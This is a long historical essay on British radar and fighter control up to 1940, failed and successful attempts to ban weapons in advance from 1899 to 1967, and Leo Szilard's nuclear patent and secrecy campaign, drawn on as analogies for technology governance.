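Watson-Watt's team chose to build stations in stages with the equipment it understood, rather than spend several more years looking for a better design. Purbeck Radar describes the plan as one full-scale station, then a group covering the Thames Estuary, then a chain along the south and east coasts. By the end of 1935 the government had approved the first five stations. The chain, later called Chain Home, was to have about twenty, from the Tyne to Southampton. Watson-Watt later made this choice into a rule that the services should be given the third-best equipment, because the second-best comes too late and the best never comes.

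Even the third-best system took time to build. The station at Bawdsey, in Suffolk, was working by August 1936, but contractors were slow to put up the roughly 250-foot masts, and the RAF had to postpone exercises planned for that autumn. After the Munich crisis, officials sped up the programme to finish the chain by April 1939.

Radar greatly increased warning time. The table below shows how long a bomber would take to reach London after first detection, assuming, as Airminded does, that the city is 50 miles from the coast. Airminded gives Chain Home's range as 120 miles, but Dowding told a conference in the summer of 1939 that the stations could detect aircraft at up to 60 miles, so the table includes both figures.

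| First detection | Miles from London | Time at 150 mph | Time at 250 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers on the coast | 50 | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Sound mirror, 25 miles out | 75 | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Radar, 60 miles out | 110 | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Radar, 120 miles out | 170 | 68 minutes | 41 minutes |

Airminded estimates that by 1940, after allowing for the time needed to climb, fighters would have had five minutes or less to spare without early warning, about ten with mirrors and more than thirty with radar. It warns that its data on aircraft performance are rough, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the data were quite inaccurate.

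Chain Home had serious faults. It could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, so from November 1939 the RAF added a second set of stations, Chain Home Low. Operators often misjudged height and could not count aircraft accurately once there were more than three. Campbell reports in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* that as late as March 1940 Dowding called radar "very capricious and unreliable", though better than nothing. It still gave him much more information about aircraft over the sea than any other source. If the RAF had waited for sets without these faults, it would probably have fought in 1940 without a complete chain.

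### The Biggin Hill trials

Even perfect radar would only have shown the RAF where the bombers were. In July 1936 Tizard asked the Air Staff for trials to find out how quickly fighters could intercept a bomber if the people directing them learned its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast. Campbell describes these trials in detail. Her father, Sholto Douglas, organised them for the Air Ministry and later replaced Dowding as head of Fighter Command, so her judgements of the two men need some caution.

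The trials began without radar on 5 August 1936 at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. The experimenters supplied the bombers' positions by other means, as a substitute for the plots they expected from the future radar chain. In the first series, the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. In the second series, the bombers could turn when they liked. The navigators on the ground had to keep working out new courses, which caused delays, and some interceptions failed.

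The team first wanted an automatic calculator, but the RAF officers decided that a practised eye was better. Alexander credits the by-eye method to Wing Commander E. O. Grenfell, who commanded the station and worked alongside a scientist, B. G. Dickens. One rule of thumb was called the "Tizzy angle", after Tizard. The controller imagines a line from the bomber to the fighter, notes the angle between this line and the bomber's course, and sends the fighter off at the same angle to the line, on the same side. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so both aircraft fly the same distance and, at equal speeds, arrive together. For example, if they start 20 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 20 miles. A faster fighter arrives first and can wait. If the bomber turns, the controller imagines a new triangle.

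The crews improved with practice. By April 1937 the controllers had brought fighters to within three miles of the bomber in 17 of 20 trials, even though the bomber was changing height, speed and course. At that distance a pilot could probably find a formation of bombers on a clear day, but probably not in cloud or darkness.

The trials used slow aircraft as bombers and did not settle how to control many interceptions at once. But they gave the RAF a working method and a core of experienced controllers while the radar chain was still being built. They also showed that controllers had to know where their own fighters were. The RAF could locate them by taking bearings on the pilots' radio signals, a technique it had been working on since 1928.

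### How a plot became an interception

By the summer of 1940, a radar report passed through several rooms before it reached a pilot. Radar operators on the coast telephoned their readings to a filter room at Bentley Priory, Fighter Command's headquarters near London. Several stations often detected the same raid but reported slightly different positions. The sets measured distance better than direction, so staff could locate a raid more precisely by drawing an arc at the distance each of two stations had measured and finding where the arcs crossed. They merged the reports into one track and tried to work out whether the aircraft were hostile.

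Other staff read the track over the telephone to the operations rooms, where plotters moved counters across large map tables. The commander of each group, a region with several sectors, chose which squadrons to send. A sector controller then guided them by radio, using the methods of Biggin Hill. Because the radar stations faced the sea, the Observer Corps took over the tracking once the raid had crossed the coast. (American engineers later handed much of this work to computers.)

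An operator's sighting took about 90 seconds to appear on the group and sector tables. In that time a bomber at 250 miles an hour flew just over six miles, so controllers had to allow for the delay. To save time, Douglas and others wanted each group to filter its own reports. Dowding objected that this would be extravagant and would make it harder to identify aircraft. The plan depended on filtering and operations sharing one table, but calculations showed that such a table would have to be 50 feet by 60, too large for plotters to work at. In May 1941, after six months in Dowding's old job, Douglas wrote that the central filter room worked quite well and that changing it would gain little.

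The system let the RAF keep most of its fighters on the ground until a raid was coming, so it no longer needed the standing patrols that had once made air defence look unaffordable. This saving, as much as the warning itself, enabled a limited number of fighters to meet the daylight raids of 1940.

Germany also had good radar sets by 1940. Its Freya early-warning set used a much shorter wavelength than Chain Home and was better in several ways. But Germany did not yet have a national system for turning readings from many stations into orders for fighters. German specialists who examined a rather crude British gun-laying set formed a low opinion of British radar as a whole. *Chain Home* adds that they failed to see the value of plotting and reporting. One likely reason is that the Luftwaffe expected to be attacking and trusted its anti-aircraft guns to protect German cities, whereas British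 officers had worried about defending London since 1915.

### Failure at night

The system achieved almost nothing at night in 1940. The Luftwaffe flew an estimated 6,135 night sorties over Britain in September, and British fighters destroyed four bombers, or about one for every 1,500 sorties. On 14 November, when German bombers devastated Coventry and killed some 550 people, Fighter Command flew 125 sorties without shooting down any bombers. Between June and December, anti-aircraft gunners claimed 102 aircraft at night, almost three times as many as fighter crews did.

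Watson-Watt had foreseen the problem in February 1936, when he warned the Tizard Committee that success in daylight would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud. His team began work on a radar set small enough to fit in a fighter, but the RAF made less progress in working out how to use one. At a meeting in April 1937 officers were still reluctant to hold night trials because of the extra difficulties, though Dowding suggested a limited number. The RAF had its first few radar-equipped fighters, converted Blenheim bombers, only days before the war began, and one of them shot down a German bomber in July 1940. The faster and better-armed Beaufighter did not reach a squadron until September, and its radar often failed in damp conditions.

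Airborne radar also could not solve the problem alone. The head of Fighter Command explained in a despatch in The Gazette that the set's range was no greater than the aircraft's height and never more than about three and a half miles. Controllers on the ground therefore had to bring the fighter within three miles of the bomber and to roughly the same height. The Biggin Hill controllers had brought fighters within three miles by day, but in 1940 controllers had no accurate way to track a bomber inland in the dark. The Observer Corps could not see it, the coastal stations faced the sea, and searchlights were little use against aircraft above 10,000 feet.

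The solution was a new ground radar, introduced in 1941, that tracked the bomber and the fighter on the same equipment so the controller could compare their positions directly. Campbell thinks this radar, together with the airborne sets, helped to end the Blitz. It did increase German bomber losses at night, but Germany was also moving its bombers east that spring to attack the Soviet Union.

Tizard attributed the poor results of late 1940 to a lack of training, maintenance and good engineering, "not to lack of science". More night trials before the war could have exposed some of these weaknesses, though they would not have produced the Beaufighter or the new ground radar much sooner. Dowding lost his command that November, partly because of the bombing of Coventry.

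The day system had gaps too. Many RAF squadrons still flew in tight formations that suited attacks on unescorted bombers but worked badly against fighters. The Defiant, a fighter with its guns in a turret, had the same weakness. Jordan points out that planners chose both after careful study. They did not foresee that Germany would occupy France, giving its fighters bases close enough to escort bombers over England.

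### Dowding and radar, or twenty years of work

The popular account gives most of the credit for winning the Battle of Britain in 1940 to radar and a few determined people. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar*, a book review, says Britain would clearly have lost the battle without radar. Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* stresses the country's unusual circumstances and "a few remarkable individuals". In a more academic version, summarised by Alexander, the political scientist Barry Posen argues that the RAF was set on bombing and had done almost nothing useful for air defence before 1934, and that civilian ministers then forced a defensive strategy on it, which Dowding, an outsider, carried out.

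Other historians stress continuity. Alexander's evidence against Posen is strong for the 1920s. In 1923 Trenchard proposed only 13 fighter squadrons out of 52, but four of his senior officers wanted between 14 and 20, and he settled on 17. By 1928 the RAF gave fighters for home defence the highest priority among its new aircraft. Some staff also stayed on into the radar period. Warrant Officer R. M. Woodley had been in charge of the fighter operations room since at least 1931, and in 1937 he helped the scientist E. J. C. Dixon develop the procedures for handling radar reports.

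John Ferris, the historian who has argued most strongly for continuity, calls British air defence the best in the world by 1934 and the Battle of Britain a walk-over. The first claim may well be true, but hardly any other country had tried to build such a system. In 1934 Britain's system was short of gunners, searchlights and observers, and its only long-range warning came from a few experimental mirrors. The second claim relies too much on hindsight and on exercise results that were a poor guide to war. Fighters intercepted 46 per cent of night raids in the 1931 exercises, although the bombers of 1940 were faster and flew higher.

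Airminded agrees with Ferris that the existing network suited radar very well. It adds that even without early warning, fighters might have caught bombers on their way home and inflicted losses too heavy for the raids to continue. But this would have been little comfort to a government that expected a knock-out blow in the first few days.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. The RAF could use radar just five years after the Daventry test because the older network was already in place. Had Britain begun to train observers, lay telephone lines and practise fighter control only in 1935, it would have had much less time to learn how the parts worked together. But the network could not have supplied the warning that radar gave, since no improvement to mirrors or observer posts would have found a bomber 60 miles out to sea. Alexander calls the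 use of scientists from 1935 an evolution rather than an innovation, which is a fair description of how the RAF sought advice but not of radar.

Dowding's own contribution is harder to separate from other people's. He insisted on the Daventry test, helped to get the money for Orfordness and commanded the system in battle, but Ashmore, Romer, Tizard, Watson-Watt and Grenfell each supplied a part of it that Dowding did not invent. He was often slow to trust the Air Ministry, although his caution about dividing up the filter room proved right.

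## Attempts to ban or jointly control weapons in advance

Governments developed masks, bombers and radar on the assumption that an enemy would have the weapon. They also tried to avoid the threat by agreeing not to use or build certain weapons, sometimes before those weapons worked. An agreement costs much less than a bomber force and makes much of the other preparation unnecessary, but only if rivals keep their word.

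### Bombs from balloons

In 1899 Russia asked the first Hague Peace Conference to ban dropping explosives from balloons or by similar means, at a time when such weapons barely existed. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes an earlier use in 1849, when Austrian forces besieging Venice sent up paper balloons carrying explosives, some of which blew back over the Austrians.

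A subcommittee voted for a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, got the full commission to limit it to five years. He argued that an unsteerable balloon would hit people uninvolved in the fighting and give its user no advantage, but that a steerable craft might strike decisive points and so save lives. In *Aerial Bombardment*, a legal study based on the conference records, Royse (1928) notes that the US government had already given the inventor Samuel Langley $50,000 for a flying machine that could carry a man, and thinks this probably influenced Crozier. Russia had its own interests, since its attempts to build a steerable airship had failed while inventors in France and Germany were making progress.

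According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, the ban expired on 4 September 1905. The Wright brothers had made their first powered flight less than two years earlier. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships could be steered. France, then the leading air power, opposed renewing the ban. The conference adopted a new version anyway, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign it. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, and neither had much of a military air programme.

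The 1907 declaration applied only to wars in which every participant was a party, so it stopped binding anyone once a single non-party joined the war. It was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

### The draft rules of 1923

Bombers had already been used in the First World War when a commission of jurists met at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23 and tried to limit what aircraft could attack. Article 24 of their draft allowed bombing only of military objectives, such as troops, depots and arms factories. Away from the land fighting, it prohibited attacks even on these if aircraft could not carry them out without bombing civilians indiscriminately.

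Royse thought this would amount to a ban on most bombing. A 4,000-pound bomb endangered people within a circle 2,400 feet across, or about 104 acres. In the more crowded parts of London, which had over forty people per acre, that circle would contain more than 4,000 people, even if the bomb hit its target exactly. In trials at the time, bombs landed up to 200 yards from their targets.

No country ratified the rules. In 1930 a British minister told the Commons that it had not been possible to get all the powers to agree (Hansard, 1930). Royse suspects that national interest shaped the draft as well as its rejection. The Netherlands and Japan both wanted the strictest possible limits. The Netherlands had little means of defending its cities, and Japan's industry was concentrated in a few places within range of China. But Royse admits that he is guessing at their motives.

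The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) still considered the jurists' rules the best available basis for a future convention. Later law adopted the idea of the military objective, notably in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The jurists' work was therefore of some use, but too late for the cities their rules might have protected in the Second World War.

### Gas and the Geneva Protocol

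The 1899 conference had also banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The chlorine at Ypres in 1915 came from cylinders, which the wording did not cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells despite the ban. The gas ban failed even though it had no five-year limit, so the time limit probably wasn't why the balloon declaration failed.

The broader Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous gases and of bacteriological weapons, which had hardly been tried. But it did not prohibit researching, making or storing either. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others ratified it with reservations, under which they were bound only towards other parties, and only as long as the enemy and its allies kept to the ban. For these countries the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed it but did not ratify it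 until 1975.

Italy had ratified the protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in 1935. Italian aircraft began attacking Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas in December of that year. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936. The protocol had no inspectors or penalties.

Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that fear of retaliation in kind restrains countries more than treaties do. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints the relevant extract. The record of gas use between 1935 and 1945 fits his argument, but the protocol may also have helped in Europe by giving both sides an obvious line to keep to. A ban on all gas is easy to understand and to check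 on a battlefield, whereas a rule that bombers may hit a factory but not the houses around it leads to accidents and arguments about who broke it first.

### Abolishing bombers, or giving them to the League

The Disarmament Conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932 considered abolishing bombers. Most governments feared air attack and would have welcomed some agreement. Overy gives several reasons why they could not reach one.

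One was civil aviation, a problem Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy had explained in 1928 in his introduction to Royse's book. If every navy sank its warships, the country with the most merchant ships could arm them and control the sea, and the country with the most commercial aircraft could likewise control the air. A ban on bombers would therefore have to include some control of airlines, which governments feared would cripple a useful new industry.

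Britain was willing to reduce its air force if others did, but it would not give up bombing entirely, because bombers were a cheap way to put down unrest in the empire. An exception for colonial policing would have left Britain with aircraft and trained crews that it could bring home in a crisis. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, and France refused to treat Germany as an equal. The RAF also campaigned against air disarmament. In a 1928 memorandum, the Chiefs of Staff had asked how anyone could "get the cat back into the bag".

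Nobody had a convincing way to check that countries were keeping an agreement either. The Soviet Union had the world's largest air force, and few governments trusted it to comply. After January 1933 they had to worry about Hitler too. The theory of the knock-out blow made this problem worse, because if a few hundred hidden bombers or converted airliners could end a war within days, even a little cheating would be intolerable. Governments that wanted a ban because they feared such an attack therefore demanded more certainty than any inspector could have provided.

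One compromise was to let only the League operate bombers, so that it could deter aggressors. This appealed to British supporters of an international air force. But governments would have had to give up their own bombers and then trust an organisation that normally needed unanimity to act. It was also unclear who would command the force or where it would be based. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and by 1934 air disarmament had failed.

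### The atomic bomb

The first serious proposal for international control of atomic weapons came before the bomb worked. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and to start negotiating. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. He had mainly made Roosevelt suspect that he was a security risk. Bohr's memorandum also said nothing about how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons. Secrecy had kept the number of people who could think about such questions small, and most of the detailed work began only after Hiroshima. (Some physicists had earlier tried to keep their research from Germany by not publishing it.)

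In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, the former head of a public power company. Its consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the report, which appeared in March. They thought inspection alone would not work, because a country could divert material from a civilian programme to a military one. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations and do other peaceful work.

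The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if the system collapsed, no country would have all the facilities on its territory. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages. The report did not say whether the authority would then keep the bombs or destroy them.

The plan also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant adding another isotope, or form, of the same element so that the fuel could still produce power but could not easily be used in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea almost immediately, and it has not proved workable. Without it, the authority would have found it much harder to separate safe activities from dangerous ones.

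President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead, as Williams (2005) recalls. His plan kept much of the earlier report but changed important parts of it:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan, 19 June |
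|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refining | Owned and run by the authority | Largely left to private industry, under licence or inspection | Remain under national control |
| American bombs | Given up in stages | Given up in late stages | Destroyed within three months |
| Opening step | Set up the authority | Survey Soviet resources | Ban atomic weapons |
| Punishment | Little detail | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | National courts, with the veto kept |

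Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Critics such as Acheson pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight regardless of the voting rules.

The order of the steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, said the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States didn't know about its research and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have lost its bombs before it had good evidence about what the Soviet Union was doing. When only one side has a weapon, it is hard to find an order that leaves neither side exposed.

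Inspection posed a similar problem. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned a great deal about Soviet industry and defences, and Stalin did not want any foreign missions in the country. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes and that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. American officers wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army, and many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the evidence on the Soviet side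 is thinner, but the available evidence makes it hard to believe that the milder Acheson–Lilienthal version would have succeeded.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years. Many policymakers preferred the view that Soviet industry was too backward to do this, so they saw little urgency in giving up the American advantage. The first Soviet test came about four years after the first American one.

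### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had a better outcome. Its parties promised not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or station them elsewhere in space. By then both the United States and the Soviet Union could probably have deployed such weapons there, but neither had. The ban held through the Cold War, although the treaty did not provide for inspecting satellites before launch.

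Neither country gave up much. An orbiting bomb passes over a given target only at certain times, has to slow down to leave orbit, and is harder to maintain and control than a missile in a silo. Both countries already had long-range missiles, which the treaty still allowed to pass through space on their way to a target.

The Soviet Union also kept the one version it wanted, a missile that could enter a low orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. This let the missile approach the United States from the south, away from the main American warning radars. The American government accepted that this did not break the treaty, and the Soviet Union deployed the missile from 1969 until the early 1980s.

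### Were the successful bans early, or just cheap?

Royse claimed that no power in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. On this view, early bans succeed only when the weapon is useless or no important country wants it. The argument becomes circular if a weapon is called effective just because governments refused to ban it. We can avoid this by comparing how developed each weapon was and which countries were already investing in it.

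| Proposed ban | State of the weapon | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | Useless in practice | Hardly anyone | Accepted for five years |
| Balloon bombing, 1907 | Steerable airships, little tested in war | France, Germany and others | Most great powers stayed out |
| Gas, 1925 | Mature | Several countries, often for retaliation | Broken in Ethiopia, largely kept in Europe |
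| Bombers, 1932–34 | Widely held | Most large powers | No agreement |
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | One country had them | The United States and the Soviet Union | No agreement |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Feasible but not deployed | Hardly anyone | Kept through the Cold War |

The two balloon declarations are the best test of whether acting early helps a ban succeed, because the proposed ban was nearly the same and the weapon was still immature both times. The difference was that by 1907 several powers expected to benefit from the weapon. The Baruch Plan also came early, when only the United States had the bomb, but that did not help because the two countries that mattered, the United States and the Soviet Union, both wanted the bomb. A ban may not have to be early, since countries that already had poison gas found it in their interest not to use it on each other.

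Timing still matters, because it affects how many countries want the weapon. Before a weapon works, no air force or industry depends on it, and governments may accept a ban because they are unsure of its value. AI Safety Fundamentals' extract from Scharre makes this point but adds that countries may also fail to see how terrible a weapon is until somebody uses it. The orbital ban may have prevented some later interest in the weapon, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the weapon's poor military value. The evidence favours low demand as the main explanation, but there are too few cases to rule out a smaller effect from acting early.

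Demand for a weapon can also fall after it exists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, came in 1968, when five countries already had them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, compares the early treaty to a picket fence. Governments strengthened it after India's nuclear test in 1974, but he thinks so few countries have the bomb mainly because most decided they were better off without it.

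In 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted a system that would give early warning if a country diverted nuclear material to weapons. This idea later became part of international nuclear inspections, but their plan for a world authority that owned the mines never came close to being adopted.

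## Leo Szilard's patent and secrecy campaign

In 1934, ten years before Bohr asked Roosevelt to open negotiations on the atomic bomb, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began trying to keep the science behind it out of dangerous hands. This was eleven years before the first bomb and more than four years before anyone knew of a physical process that could power one.

People often cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. Katja Grace checked this story in a 72-page study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews, one with Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and warns that nobody has independently checked them. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the case was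 interesting because the danger was novel, most scientists were unconcerned, and Szilard had little chance to learn from feedback.

### A chain reaction without an element

Szilard fled Germany for London in 1933 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that September. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter an atom's nucleus without being electrically repelled. If the nucleus then released two neutrons, these could enter two more nuclei and release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Neutrons that escape through the surface cannot continue the chain, so the material has to be thick enough for most of them to hit a nucleus first.

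Szilard worked on this problem in a draft patent application, *Transmutation of chemical elements*. His equation implies that the wall of a large hollow sphere must be at least about (π/2) × a × √(f/3) thick, where a is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions and f is the average number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron. If f were 12, the minimum thickness would be about 3a. This was an early version of the idea of critical mass, but Szilard didn't know of any element that would produce new neutrons in this way.

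Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium, until December 1938. According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard considered beryllium and iodine as candidates but had no money for a systematic search. His draft patent mentions uranium and thorium as elements that might break up and release energy, but he removed that claim from the final version.

Wellerstein goes through the patent on his blog, Restricted Data. In the patent's first example, carbon and beryllium exchange single and double neutrons, so the reaction continues but never grows. Each round would release about a hundredth of the energy of one fission. Szilard also suggested a beryllium reaction that would double the number of neutrons, but it would have used up energy. Nobody had shown that double neutrons existed, though a commenter on the post points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had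 proposed them in 1920. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor a working reactor, and that it was reasonable to dismiss it at the time.

### The secret patent

Szilard filed his specifications in June and July 1934 and completed them in April 1935. The *Patents and Designs Act 1907* allowed an inventor to assign an improvement in munitions to the War Office or the Admiralty under a binding secrecy agreement. The War Office turned Szilard down, but the Admiralty accepted in February 1936 after F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford and later Lord Cherwell, wrote in his support. Szilard had told the Admiralty that his process might lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The patent stayed secret until 1949.

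It is unclear what Szilard expected the patent to achieve. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), thinks he wanted some control over the use of his idea, and a patent was the only means a scientist had. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein says that Szilard hoped the British military would examine the idea and pay for research, and never thought that a patent would stop German scientists. MIRI leaves the question open and concludes that the patent achieved neither aim. The Admiralty funded nothing, and the document contained little worth stealing. It mainly helped Szilard himself, because he had been thinking about neutron chain reactions for five years when fission was discovered.

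Success might have been worse than failure, because a well-funded search through the elements might have reached uranium and revealed fission to physicists, including those in Germany, years before the war. Fermi's experiments in Italy were already splitting uranium in 1934, though nobody realised it. Hargittai reports that Szilard was later glad he had not started the search in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first.

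In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They also disliked secrecy and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

### The appeals of 1939

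Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He wanted to know whether splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and he wanted physicists to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, responded "Nuts!" When a colleague asked what he meant, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume the worst and take precautions.

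On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying fission. He said he might later cable a proposal for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops entered what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to delay publication. On 31 March another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, cabled the French with a fuller plan. Scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France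 and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, supported the plan and expected British journals to cooperate. A Washington laboratory agreed to withhold its future papers, and Bohr went along despite his doubts. But the French replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in Washington. Szilard answered that this work concerned only the few neutrons that uranium releases some seconds after fission, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

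Weart gives several reasons for Joliot's refusal. Joliot believed in open science and feared that losing credit would mean losing funding for nuclear power research. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away at best. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia, or that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

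On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Education Ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. A British physicist alerted his government. The campaign had held up the Columbia papers for only a few weeks.

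Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded, but this seems too generous, because fission was already public and German physicists had good reason to look for the neutrons themselves. If Joliot had kept silent, that would probably have delayed official interest in Germany, but it is hard to say for how long.

### Self-censorship in America

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper arguing that a reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his thesis. Because young physicists needed publications to build their reputations, Szilard suggested paying those who gave them up. The government's small uranium committee did nothing. At a meeting in April,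 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication, but in June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published an account of the first step in the same process.

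Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed secrecy with Szilard, was already organising a voluntary system through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Editors sent him papers on fission, and his group circulated the sensitive ones privately. Breit promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks he had almost complete control over American publications on fission. Germany's defeat of France had made this much easier. Ernest Lawrence, the head of a major laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

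This was far closer to what Szilard had wanted, and Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution. The campaign got physicists used to reviewing papers for security, and the government later took over and extended the practice. The scientists expected the secrecy to be temporary, but much of it lasted long after the war.

### The graphite measurement

The best argument that secrecy slowed Germany concerns a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist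 who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure for carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The main evidence against this comes from Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data. Bothe had measured how far neutrons spread through a ball of graphite from the German firm Siemens. The formula he used was

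σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where σₐ is the absorption per atom, N the density of atoms, σₛ a measure of how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and L the distance. Bothe's value for σₛ was about a fifth too low, so his absorption came out too high. The Americans made the same mistake. Correcting it lowers all the results, but the German graphite is still the worst.

| Graphite | Absorption as first calculated (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
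|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| U.S. Graphite | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, purified | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Boron matters so much because one boron atom absorbs about as many slow neutrons as 240,000 carbon atoms. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning some graphite and measuring the ash, but much of the boron escaped during burning. Fermi had the same problem that month. Szilard guessed the cause, and so did Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen, who reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941.

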